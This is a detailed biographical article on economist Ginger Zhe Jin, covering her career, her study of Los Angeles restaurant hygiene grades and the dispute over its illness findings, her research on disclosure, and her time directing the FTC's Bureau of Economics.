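# Ginger Zhe Jin, economist and former director of the FTC Bureau of Economics

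## Education, university posts and editorial work

Ginger Zhe Jin is an economist who works in industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and how markets for particular goods work. Most of her research is about information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, a restaurant owner knows more than a customer about how clean the kitchen is. Jin became known for a study of the hygiene grades posted by restaurants in Los Angeles County. She later directed the Bureau of Economics at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and since then she has written a good deal about data and privacy.

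Jin's graduate course on industrial organization at the University of Maryland covers five themes: price discrimination (charging different customers different prices for the same thing), cartels and collusion, the estimation of demand, the entry of new firms into a market, and information economics. Most of her work is in information economics, which she has applied to an unusually wide range of subjects. The university's profile of her lists applications including food safety, health insurance, prescription drugs, e-commerce, air quality, blood donation, vaccination and dealings within families. An older biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Ginger Zhe Jin*, lists her primary fields as industrial organization, health economics and the economics of the family. The Maryland profile adds e-commerce, data and technology.

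### From Hefei and Beijing to Los Angeles

Jin's CV, dated November 25, 2025, is the fullest record of her career (Jin, 2025). She interned at the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, for part of 1991. She earned a bachelor of engineering in economic management from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1992 and a master's degree from the bank's graduate school in April 1995.

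By 1996 she was a teaching assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she earned a second master's in 1998 and a doctorate in economics in August 2000. Her advisers were Thomas N. Hubbard and V. Joseph Hotz. The federal agency that funds research on health care quality supported her dissertation with a grant in 1999–2000. In a 2008 article in the *Economic Journal*, she, Hotz and Lingxin Hao treated risky behavior by teenagers as a game between parents and children, in which parents have a reputation to maintain.

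### Maryland, and the move to Boston University

Jin joined the University of Maryland, College Park, as an assistant professor in 2000. She became an associate professor in 2008 and a full professor in 2012, and has held the Neil Moskowitz chair since August 2024, according to her CV. She was a visiting professor at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management from 2010 to 2015.

She took leave from Maryland from August 2015 to July 2017 to work at the FTC, first as a visiting staff economist and then, from January 2016, as director of the Bureau of Economics. The agency gave her its Distinguished Service Award in 2017. She took a second long leave, from January 2019 to May 2020, to work at Amazon.

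Jin built three of her Maryland courses from scratch: the graduate course in industrial organization, an undergraduate course on the economics of big data, and an earlier undergraduate course in computer methods. The computer course held all its classes and exams in a computer lab because it aimed to have students work with real data themselves. Jin won the economics department's graduate teaching award in 2004, 2009 and 2011. She has chaired or co-chaired the dissertation committees of ten students who have since graduated, eight of whom are also her co-authors. One of them, Matthew Chesnes, went to the FTC.

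Jin's CV lists 61 published or forthcoming journal articles, several of which have won prizes. "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?", an experimental study of disclosure written with Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, was named the best paper of 2021 by the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. Two studies of online behavior won conference prizes. One was on how consumers responded when foreign pharmacies lost access to sponsored search results, and the other was on whether mobile messages can get people to form groups for a good cause. An article on modernizing US antitrust practice, written with D. Daniel Sokol and Liad Wagman, won a 2024 Antitrust Writing Award.

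Jin now appears to work at Boston University. *Ginger Jin*, a profile from Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy where she also works, lists her as the Allen and Kelli Questrom Professor at the university's Questrom School of Business. The profile gives no start date, and Boston University does not seem to have published one, or a page on her.

On the limited evidence available, Jin most likely moved from Maryland to Boston University around the middle of 2026. Her November 2025 CV still placed her at Maryland. Boston University's *Endowed Chairs & Faculty Scholars* listed five Allen and Kelli Questrom Professors in January 2026, and Jin was not among them. On April 17, the university's *Questrom Chair Full Professor* (2026) invited applications from any discipline for another tenured post with that title. The advertisement names no candidate, so it may be unrelated to her. In May, Maryland's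 website still listed her as its Neil Moskowitz Professor, though university websites can be out of date. She would already have known her former student Mario Leccese and another co-author, Dokyun Lee, who both work at Boston University.

### The National Bureau of Economic Research

Jin has also had a long affiliation with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, nonprofit research network founded in 1920. Affiliation is an honor, and affiliates keep their university posts and salaries. They take part in the network's meetings and can issue papers in its working paper series, which economists read closely. The two main ranks are faculty research fellow, held mostly by junior academics, and research associate, held by academics with tenure at their home universities. Jin became a fellow in 2005, as an assistant professor, and a research associate in 2012, the year she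 became a full professor. She suspended the affiliation during both of her leaves.

Economists circulate drafts, called working papers, before a journal has reviewed them. Journal publication can take many years, so people who follow only the journals see the research late. A study of migration in China by Jin, Yuyu Chen and Yang Yue was an NBER working paper by November 2013 and came out in a journal in April 2024.

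In a recent example of her work, *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) study a sender who has private information and may reveal it or stay silent. A receiver has to guess what the sender knows. The receiver also sees a public signal correlated with the private information, and is partly naive, meaning not suspicious enough of silence. A student with excellent school grades and a middling test score is in roughly the sender's position when applying to a college that does not require scores. If the student leaves the score out, a naive admissions officer will tend to assume that it matches the grades.

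The model yields a formula for the threshold above which senders disclose, and Chen and Jin tested it by varying the correlation in a laboratory experiment. Senders disclosed less as the public signal became more favorable. When senders stayed silent, receivers moved their guesses toward the signal. The public signal can therefore leave receivers worse informed than no signal would, because it reduces disclosure. The loss is greatest when the correlation is moderate, because a very weak signal barely changes beliefs and a very strong one is nearly as good as the disclosure it replaces.

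### Editing journals

Her CV shows that Jin has been an editor or associate editor of journals almost continuously since 2005. Much of an economist's influence over other economists comes through journals. An editor decides whether to reject a submission at once or send it to referees, and chooses the referees. The referees often disagree. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for a revision, and for a revision decides which of the referees' demands the writers must meet. Associate editors mostly advise and referee.

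| Journal | Role and dates |
|---|---|
| *International Journal of Industrial Organization* | Associate editor, 2005–2008; co-editor, 2008–2011; managing editor since January 2023 |
| *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy* | Co-editor, 2008–2015 and October 2017 to July 2022 |
| *Quantitative Marketing and Economics* | Area editor, 2014–2016 |
| *RAND Journal of Economics* | Associate editor, September 2017 to December 2022 |
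| *Marketing Science*, special issue on consumer protection | Guest senior editor, 2017–2019 |
| *Journal of Industrial Economics* | Advisory board member since January 2021 |

Jin took a break from her work for the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy* that covered her time at the FTC. She kept editing while on leave at Amazon, according to a profile from Luohan Academy, a research institute where she is a fellow, which lists her as editing for three journals at once. The *Marketing Science* issue came out in February 2020 with an introduction by Jin, Avi Goldfarb and K. Sudhir. She was on the board of the Industrial Organization Society in 2014–2015 and has been on it again since 2021.

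### Companies, consultancies and funders

Jin's largest corporate tie is to Amazon, where she was an Amazon Scholar and Senior Principal Economist until May 2020. Her CV gives November 2018 as the start date, while short biographies, including the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Ginger Jin* and *Ginger Jin* from ITIF, a technology policy think tank, give January 2019. Her leave from Maryland began in January 2019, so she probably took up the post two months earlier and the biographies give only the period of leave. The CV also lists her as an academic research consultant to Amazon from June 2020 to August 2024, when she was back at Maryland.

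For part of that time, from June 2021 to February 2025, she also advised the Brattle Group. She then moved to Compass Lexecon, where she is a senior consultant. Both firms supply economic analysis and expert witnesses, often for companies and law firms in competition cases, and former chief economists of the antitrust agencies are natural recruits. In announcing her arrival, Compass Lexecon (2025) quoted her as looking forward to helping its experts "provide solutions for their clients navigating complex issues."

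She has been a fellow at Luohan Academy since May 2021. She has moderated several of its events, including a 2021 discussion of technology and equality in the digital economy.

In 2011, Jin served on a National Academies committee that examined what would happen if the US government published food safety data on individual plants. In April 2014 she testified on drug safety before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her CV also lists two friend-of-the-court briefs (filings by people who are not parties to a case) as unpaid service. Both were filed in cases against Google: *Gonzalez v. Google* at the Supreme Court in January 2023, and Epic Games' suit at a federal appeals court in December 2024. She signed each with other economists or lawyers.

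Public agencies, foundations and policy organizations have funded her research. The National Science Foundation supported her early work on restaurants with Phillip Leslie from 2001 to 2004. The NET Institute, which supports research on networks, gave her a 2008 grant to study the lending website Prosper.com. George Mason University awarded her a privacy fellowship in 2017–2018 and later funding for two research roundtables. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth funded her work with Wagman on technology mergers and innovation from 2022 to 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics funded her research from 2023 to 2025, and its *Ginger Zhe Jin* lists her as an academic affiliate.

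Local governments handle most restaurant inspections in the United States and keep the results in different formats. From December 2011, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded a project by Jin, Leslie and the computer scientist Ben Bederson to combine these results in a single standardized national database. A Maryland state program for turning university research into products added a grant in May 2014. The project led to Hazel Analytics, a company that promotes the use of open government data, which Jin co-founded in October 2014, the month the Sloan grant ended. She was a board member and chief data scientist there until November 2018, when, according to her CV, she started at Amazon, and again from August 2020 to April 2023.

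## Restaurant hygiene grades and the study of disclosure

If diners cannot tell a clean restaurant from a dirty one, cleanliness attracts no extra customers, so owners have little reason to pay for it. Disclosure, or making information about quality or risk available to buyers, should help. Yet by the early 2000s, most studies of real markets had found that informing consumers did little to change how firms behaved. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie attributed these findings to limitations in the research. Measuring the effect requires a sudden change in what buyers know that the firms did not cause. Such changes are rare, but one had recently occurred in Los Angeles County.

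### Grade cards in Los Angeles County

Over three evenings in November 1997, the CBS station in Los Angeles aired "Behind the Kitchen Door," a hidden-camera report on unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post their hygiene grades in the window. The rule took effect on January 16, 1998.

The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. An inspector started from 100 points and deducted a set number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature or three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score instead of a letter.

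Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Until a city did, its restaurants got the same cards but could choose whether to post them. By the last quarter of 1998, about 80 percent of the restaurants in the study were in cities that required posting. Because cities adopted the rule at different times, Jin and Leslie could compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure. They checked whether cities with cleaner or richer restaurants had adopted the rule sooner, and found no significant link.

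They combined the county's record of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax records that showed each restaurant's quarterly revenue. The records had no common identifier, so they had to match restaurants by name and address. That left 13,544 restaurants with usable records, or 57 percent of the county's total. The average scores of these restaurants were close to those of the full set.

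### Scores and revenue

The average inspection score rose from about 75 in 1996 to 90 at the end of 1998, but most of the rise came from changes in scoring rather than the grade cards. In July 1997 the county dropped the inspector's subjective overall rating from the score, which added about 8 points. A smaller change in March 1998 added about 2 more. Jin and Leslie compared each restaurant's scores before and after the cards and subtracted the effect of both changes. Mandatory posting raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, and voluntary posting raised them by 3.3 points, or 3.9 percent.

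This evidence is weaker than it may look. Every restaurant inspected after January 16 received a card, so there was no comparison group without cards. The second scoring change also came only two months after the cards, which left little time to tell the two effects apart.

The revenue comparison is stronger. Inspectors visited at random times, so in early 1998 some restaurants had cards while similar ones were still waiting for an inspection. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. With mandatory posting, customers evidently read the cards and cared about the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C.

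Where posting was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 percent, and those with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suspected that customers had misunderstood the rule. News coverage had stressed that posting was mandatory, so a customer who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide its grade without losing much business.

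Inspectors may have become more lenient, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens got cleaner. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterward it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were overlooking an occasional violation to spare a restaurant a B.

They therefore looked at violations that inspectors can't easily ignore, such as poor ventilation or a damaged wall, because the next inspector is likely to notice that the problem has been there for some time. These violations fell by about 19 percent, which suggests that restaurants made real improvements. The other evidence came from hospitals.

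### The dispute over hospital admissions

Hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles County fell 13 percent, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while they rose 3 percent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie used difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Their unaffected groups were the rest of California and patients with digestive disorders that do not come from food. They estimated that mandatory posting of hygiene grades cut foodborne admissions by 20 percent and voluntary posting cut them by 13 percent.

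Some of the drop could have come from diners moving to cleaner restaurants, without any restaurant improving its hygiene. Jin and Leslie used the revenue data to track this shift and concluded that it did not explain the whole drop.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since the study came out. In 61 percent of the policy debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the study's 20 percent figure on illness.

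Ho and colleagues had also believed it. They were designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and King County, and planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome. But admissions for foodborne illness are so few, and vary so much, that even a 20 percent drop would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records for 1983–2009 and reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964.

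The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which struck Southern California, peaked around 1994 and largely spared the north. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch appear to have been the main source. Egg producers responded by testing, vaccinating hens and adopting stricter safety rules, and cases fell across the region for years. Between 1994 and 1999, the rate of reported salmonella fell from 25.2 to 11.8 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the peak, and so covered only the decline.

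Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies a method where there was no treatment and so should find no effect. They ran the 2003 model on the rest of Southern California as if it had adopted the cards in 1998. The model produced an "effect" statistically indistinguishable from the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the model, which allowed foodborne illness and other digestive disorders to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but only a shared trend in the comparison area. The table shows how this distorted the estimates when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in admissions after the cards arrived, in log points, which are close to percentages.

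| Model and illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trends: foodborne | −19 | −19 | 0 |
| Separate trends: other digestive | +8 | +9 | −1 |
| 2003 model: foodborne | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| 2003 model: other digestive | +9 | −5 | +14 |

The estimated effect of the grade cards is the difference for foodborne illness minus the difference for other digestive illness. It is about zero when each kind of illness has its own trend. In the 2003 model, it is a drop of about 28, nearly all of which comes from using a shared trend of −5 that fits neither kind of illness.

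In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They found that the fall was pronounced relative to central and northern California but insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the cards may have spilled over into neighboring counties. In a rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results from the corrected model, which roughly halved their estimate, are "more trustworthy."

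The spillover explanation is hard to believe. Handan-Nader and Ho point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, yet in the 2003 model, the full drop appears throughout the region by the first quarter of 1998. Jin and Leslie's own data show that few restaurants even in Los Angeles had cards by then, and that the average restaurant went without one for about 85 percent of that quarter. When Handan-Nader and Ho added hospital data for 1993 and 1994, they found that admissions in Los Angeles were already following a different trend from those in the north before the cards were introduced, which makes the north a poor comparison.

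The critics have the stronger argument, and the 20 percent figure should no longer count as an established result. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the corrected estimate for mandatory posting is zero, but the margin of error is about 20 percent in either direction, so the estimate could easily have missed a modest reduction in illness from the cards.

The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But the dispute weakens the claim that kitchens got cleaner, which now depends mainly on the drop in building violations because the hospital evidence is in doubt. How well grades measure hygiene may also vary by place. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable.

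### Why sellers stay silent

Before 1998, any restaurant in Los Angeles with a good score could have advertised it with a poster. Economic theory predicts most would have done so. Suppose a seller's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller can prove it at no cost but cannot lie. Buyers assume a silent seller has the average quality of all silent sellers. At first that average is 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, and their average is 2, so those with a 3 disclose. The average then falls to 1.5, those with a 2 disclose, and only sellers with a 1 stay silent.

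Economists call this unraveling. If it worked reliably, governments would have little need to mandate disclosure. They would only have to give sellers a cheap and trustworthy way to prove their quality.

The grade cards gave restaurants a way to disclose their hygiene, and scores rose almost as much where posting was voluntary as where it was mandatory. This result is consistent with unraveling, though restaurants in cities without mandatory posting may have been preparing for it. Jin and Leslie warned against treating the result as strong evidence for or against the theory.

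Maricopa County, Arizona, offered a better test when it introduced voluntary grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with poor results tended not to post, as expected, but the best A restaurants also posted less often than weaker A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best were countersignaling, or withholding their grades to show that they had no need to boast.

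Sellers in real markets may stay silent for many reasons, so it is hard to tell from market data whether buyers are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In a 2018 draft of the study, 324 people played a game much like the example above. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the truth. Each session had 45 rounds.

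Senders revealed about 95 percent of the 4s and 5s but hid most of the 2s. Senders with a 2 earned more by staying silent than by revealing it, because receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent. In theory, receivers should assume that a silent sender has a 1.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Receivers knew that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they overestimated how often senders hid 2s and 3s, so they thought the hidden numbers were higher than they were. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average. Many people played shrewdly as senders but naively as receivers, so the receivers' mistakes were not due to some players failing to understand the game. People seem to find it harder to work out what someone else's silence means than to see when staying silent would help them.

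Neither practice nor switching roles between rounds fixed this. Players behaved as the theory predicts only when they learned after every round what the number had been, whether the sender had revealed it and what the receiver had guessed. Some players were instead told late in the session how often each number had been disclosed overall, and that was not enough. Consumers are usually in a worse position than any of these players. A diner at a restaurant with no grade in the window seldom finds out what the grade was, and people buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from experience. This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, though a laboratory game cannot show how large the problem is in any particular market.

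The senders in this game could not lie, but sellers often can, and unraveling depends on claims being backed by proof. Jin and Kato (2006), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied baseball cards sold in online auctions. They bought half of their cards from sellers who claimed high quality and half from sellers who made modest claims or none, and then paid professionals to grade them. They compared the grades with the prices that other buyers paid for cards with similar claims. Jin and Kato found that some buyers believed claims that were not credible and paid more without getting better cards.

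Buyers also tend to know something about a seller before the seller discloses anything, for example from a restaurant's online reviews. Chen and Jin's 2026 study covers this situation, and its formula for when senders disclose includes classical unraveling as a special case. A fully suspicious buyer would assume the worst about a silent seller even if the reviews were good, so the reviews would not stop the unraveling.

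Reviews matter a great deal when the buyer is naive and infers nothing from a seller's silence. If quality again runs from 1 to 5, this buyer guesses 3 when there are no reviews, and sellers with a 4 or a 5 disclose. If bad reviews lower the guess to 2.2, sellers with a 3 disclose too. If good reviews raise it to 4.2, a seller with a 4 does better by staying silent, and only those with a 5 disclose. The silence of Maricopa County's best restaurants may have a similar cause, although Bederson and colleagues favored countersignaling as the explanation. A regulator that publishes a rough rating should therefore consider whether the rating will lead good sellers to stop publishing more exact information.

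## Director of economics at the Federal Trade Commission, and later views of the agency

Jin went to the FTC in August 2015 for a sabbatical, hoping to work on consumer protection, the part of the agency's work closest to her research on disclosure. She recalled on a 2024 Technology Policy Institute podcast, *FTC Actions on Antitrust Reforms*, that the agency turned out to want her as director of its Bureau of Economics. Chairwoman Edith Ramirez appointed her in November 2015, and she took over from Francine Lafontaine in January 2016. Antitrust was less familiar to Jin, and in its announcement the FTC also named an antitrust specialist, Alison Oldale, as one of her deputies.

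In January 2017, President Trump made the Republican commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen acting chairman. After Ramirez left the next month, three of the commission's five seats were empty. Jin stayed under Ohlhausen until July 2017 and then went back to Maryland. When the FTC announced Jin's departure, Ohlhausen praised her "sound economic reasoning and advice." Michael Vita, who had joined the agency in 1984, became acting director.

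### What the bureau and its director do

In 2016, the bureau had about 80 economists with doctorates and the FTC had about 650 lawyers, according to *Economics at the FTC* (Jin, Hanner and colleagues, 2016). About two-thirds of the economists worked on competition and the rest on consumer protection.

Companies must report large mergers to the FTC and the Department of Justice before completing them. In fiscal year 2015 they reported 1,801, and the two agencies opened full investigations into 47. In an FTC investigation, economists join the lawyers on the case team. They discuss data and possible theories of harm with the merging companies and their economists, estimate whether prices would rise, and check any claims that the merger would cut costs. If the FTC sues, they help prepare the evidence and may testify. In a consumer protection case, economists estimate how much a company's conduct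 cost consumers and whether a proposed settlement would make up for it.

The bureau also does research that is not tied to a case. For a 2016 study of companies that buy patents and make money by accusing others of infringing them, the FTC used its legal powers to obtain confidential licenses. Carlson, Jin and colleagues (2017), in a second *Economics at the FTC* paper, describe two business models among the 22 companies that responded. Four companies negotiated licenses covering hundreds or thousands of patents, usually without suing first. The other 18 sued and then settled quickly for small sums, and they brought 96 percent of the lawsuits in the study.

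*A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* (Pautler 2015) describes the bureau's economists as wearing "two hats." They help the lawyers build a case and advise the commissioners on whether to bring it. An economist may therefore spend months helping with a case and then recommend dropping it. To keep the advice independent, lawyers and economists send the commissioners separate memos.

The director supervises the economists and advises the commissioners, who decide whether to sue or settle. The chair appoints the director and can dismiss him or her at any time. Directors do not usually dictate the staff's recommendations, because the bureau's managers have traditionally let staff economists reach their own.

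In the month Jin arrived, a sitting commissioner questioned the bureau's independence. Wright (2015), in *Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, pointed out that one or two economists typically sign the bureau's memo, while six to a dozen lawyers sign theirs. He thought this imbalance sometimes led economists to compromise by recommending a settlement, rather than closing the case, when their analysis showed that a merger was unlikely to do harm. That makes little sense, since a settlement also requires reason to believe that harm is likely.

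Wright also worried that directors, most of whom are academics on leave for a year or two, have little reason to start fights whose benefits will come after they have left. Jin's 18 months fit this pattern. But Wright acknowledged that a director with a university post to return to may find it easier to take an unpopular stand.

### Two hospital mergers and a food distributor

Each year the director and some co-authors write a review of the bureau's recent work, so Jin's name on the 2016 and 2017 reviews does not mean that she did the analysis they describe. She was director during much of the work covered in the 2017 review, which includes the FTC's 2016 litigation over two hospital mergers, one between Penn State Hershey Medical Center and PinnacleHealth System in Pennsylvania and the other between Advocate and NorthShore in the Chicago area.

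Both cases depended on how far patients would travel to a hospital. If the market covers a wide area, the merging hospitals have many rivals and the merger looks harmless. The standard test is whether a single owner of every hospital in an area could raise prices by a small but significant amount, usually 5 percent. If so, the area counts as a market.

Patients rarely see hospital prices, because insurers negotiate them. The FTC therefore asked whether an insurer would pay 5 percent more to avoid selling a plan that included none of the area's hospitals. In the Hershey case, it concluded that insurers would pay that much more for hospitals in four counties around Harrisburg. Residents overwhelmingly preferred local hospitals, and insurers said they would pay much more rather than lose the merged system. One insurer had already sold a plan without Hershey, and it lost most of its members when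 Pinnacle left the plan too.

The hospitals replied that the market had to be larger because many of Hershey's patients came from outside the four counties. They relied on a 1970s method named after the economists Kenneth Elzinga and Thomas Hogarty. It defines a market as an area where at least 75 percent of customers buy locally and no more than 25 percent of sales go to outsiders. The trial judge agreed with the hospitals, and a judge in Chicago also rejected the FTC's market there.

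Carlson and colleagues explain why the method fails for hospitals. A patient who drives 50 miles to Hershey for surgery pays about the same out of pocket as she would closer to home, so her trip doesn't show how patients respond to prices. Her willingness to travel also doesn't help an insurer in Harrisburg, whose members mostly want a hospital nearby. This explanation comes from the FTC's side, but Elzinga himself signed briefs supporting the agency. Appeals courts reversed both rulings, and all four hospital systems abandoned their plans.

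The 2016 review mostly covers cases from before Jin's time, including Sysco's attempt to buy US Foods for about $8 billion. Both companies deliver food to customers such as restaurants and hospitals, many of which ask distributors for bids. Suppose three distributors could serve a hotel chain at a cost of $100, $105 and $120 per delivery. The cheapest wins by bidding just under $105. If it merges with the second, it can bid just under $120, and it has no reason to pass on any savings from the merger. If the second and third merge instead, the price stays the same, or falls if the merger cuts their costs.

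Bureau economists therefore looked for customers whose two best options were Sysco and US Foods. These included many national chains, because no other distributor had a nationwide network. The companies offered to sell 11 distribution centers to a regional rival, Performance Food Group. But Sysco's national customers would still have been about 50 percent farther, on average, from the rival's centers than from Sysco's. The companies also argued that their greater size would bring savings, which implied that a smaller rival would struggle to compete. A court blocked the merger in June 2015.

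### Volkswagen's diesels and the cost of a data breach

The largest consumer protection matter of Jin's term involved Volkswagen, which knew the true emissions of its diesel cars when buyers did not. The company sold or leased more than 550,000 "clean diesel" vehicles in the United States between 2008 and 2015, with software that hid their emissions during government tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The FTC sued in March 2016, and by February 2017 it had reached two settlements that could pay consumers a total of more than $11.2 billion.

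Economists normally estimate the harm from a false claim by asking what people would have paid for the same product if they had known the truth. That method did not work here because regulators would not have allowed these cars on the market if they had known the truth, so every buyer would have bought something else. The bureau's framework therefore compares the diesel with an imaginary car that is identical except that its emissions are ordinary and legal.

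Suppose a buyer paid $25,000 for the diesel, and the ordinary car would have cost $22,500. Just before the scandal, both cars had lost 40 percent of their value, so the diesel was worth $15,000 and the ordinary car $13,500. The scandal then cut the diesel's value to $10,000. The buyer also regrets the extra pollution and would have paid $1,000 to avoid causing it. The injury is the $2,500 premium for clean emissions, plus the $3,500 gap between what the two cars are now worth, plus the $1,000 of regret, for a total of $7,000.

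Carlson and colleagues give a formula for what Volkswagen should pay to buy the car back. It starts with the $15,000 the diesel was worth before the scandal. That price still includes 60 percent of the premium, so the formula adds only the other 40 percent, or $1,000. It then adds $1,000 for the regret and, say, $500 for the time and fees involved in replacing the car, for a total of $17,500. After subtracting that $500 and the $10,000 the car is now worth, the owner comes out $7,000 ahead, which equals the injury. Less of the payment depends on estimates under this approach, because used-car prices are easy to look up.

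Buyback payments ranged from $12,000 to $60,000, depending on the vehicle. Owners who kept their cars and had the emissions reduced would get $5,000 to $18,000. For cars that Volkswagen could not fully repair, owners could choose between a buyback and a partial fix, if regulators approved one. This choice let the most upset owners return their cars. The FTC concluded that the settlements fully compensated owners, but its models and data are confidential, so outsiders can't check this. The amount for regret is especially uncertain because regret has no market price.

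Jin and colleagues took a similar approach to data breaches in the 2016 review. Their example is the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose networks hackers entered three times between April 2008 and January 2010. Customers who wrongly believe that a company protects their data as well as other companies do will pay too much for its services. The overpayment equals the extra risk of identity theft multiplied by its cost to a victim.

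For example, suppose a hotel chain has a 50 percent chance of a breach, and 10 percent of customers whose data is exposed suffer fraud. Each customer then has a 5 percent risk of fraud. If the risk at a typical company is 1 percent and fraud costs a victim $200, each customer overpays by $8. With 500,000 customers, the total injury is $4 million. Customers overpay only if the chance of a breach is above 10 percent.

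A federal crime survey provides data on how common fraud is and what it costs, and banks may know how often exposed cards lead to fraud. The chance of a breach is much harder to estimate, so Jin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. The method also counts only the costs of identity theft, so it probably misses some of the harm. Wyndham settled without this kind of calculation becoming public. It agreed to set up a security program with annual audits.

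### Merger policy after the FTC

Jin later said that running the bureau had made her think more about antitrust. She criticized how the agency changed under Lina Khan, its chair from 2021 to 2025. Most of the argument was about the merger guidelines, in which the FTC and the Department of Justice explain how they decide which mergers to challenge. The guidelines are not law, but courts often rely on them.

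The agencies set out to rewrite the guidelines in January 2022. Khan believed that lax enforcement had led to concentrated markets, higher prices, lower wages and less innovation, according to *DOJ and FTC Issue Draft Merger Guidelines* (2023), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The Department of Justice (2022) noted that the existing guidelines did not cover in detail features of digital markets such as free products and the pooling of data.

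Jin, Leccese and Wagman's *Comments on Request for Information on Merger Enforcement* (March 2022) examined whether the five largest technology companies are unusual in how they buy other firms. An FTC study had described hundreds of these companies' smaller acquisitions but had not compared them with acquisitions by other firms. Jin and her co-authors made that comparison using commercial databases. She said on the podcast that the five companies accounted for less than 2 percent of the technology acquisitions in the data. This is a useful corrective, but a count of deals is a poor measure of their importance, because buying one serious rival can do more harm than buying a hundred tiny firms.

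The draft guidelines came out in July 2023. In *The Draft Merger Guidelines Risk Reducing Innovation*, Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2023) objected mainly to how the draft treated potential entrants, companies that are not yet in a market but might enter it. They argued that founders and investors take risks on a startup partly because a larger company may buy it, so fewer people will start companies if regulators close off that route. Large companies are also good at turning a startup's invention into products that many people can buy.

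Jin added on the podcast that the guidelines define potential entrants too broadly. A company may count as one because it operates in a neighboring market, or because it once considered entering and decided not to. A large company may also buy a startup to enter another large company's market, which would increase competition. The agencies worry that when a company able to enter on its own buys its way in instead, the market loses the additional competitor it would have gained.

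Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably varies by market. Jin's own figures somewhat weaken her argument as it applies to the five largest companies. If they make so few of the acquisitions, stopping some of theirs would leave founders with many other possible buyers, though perhaps not ones willing to pay as much. But the guidelines apply to every buyer, so they could affect startups more widely. When she wrote both pieces, Jin was a research consultant to Amazon, one of the five, a role her CV dates from June 2020 to August 2024.

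The final guidelines, published in December 2023, dropped some of the draft's language presuming that such mergers are harmful. Jin thought this was an improvement and credited the public comments, but she found too many statements that a merger "could" or "may" do harm. She wanted the agencies to weigh the likelihood of harm against the loss from blocking a good merger. But some of this language is unavoidable, because the law prohibits mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition.

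Seventeen former chief economists of the two agencies, including Lafontaine but not Jin, made a narrower criticism in a letter to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. They took no position on the details of the draft but asked the agencies to separate the economics from the legal argument so that courts would not dismiss the guidelines as advocacy.

More broadly, Jin argues that the FTC has fallen behind the industries it regulates. In "Preserving the Institutional Value of the FTC in the Digital Era," published in 2025, she and Wagman urged the agency to overhaul its technology and lead a public debate on how to modernize antitrust. Jin said on the podcast that the FTC still gathers most of its data case by case and does not monitor consumer complaints in real time. She suggested that it publish lists of questions for academics to study, which would cost very little. She also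 thought it wasteful to settle policy through years of lawsuits and appeals when the agency could hold an open debate first.

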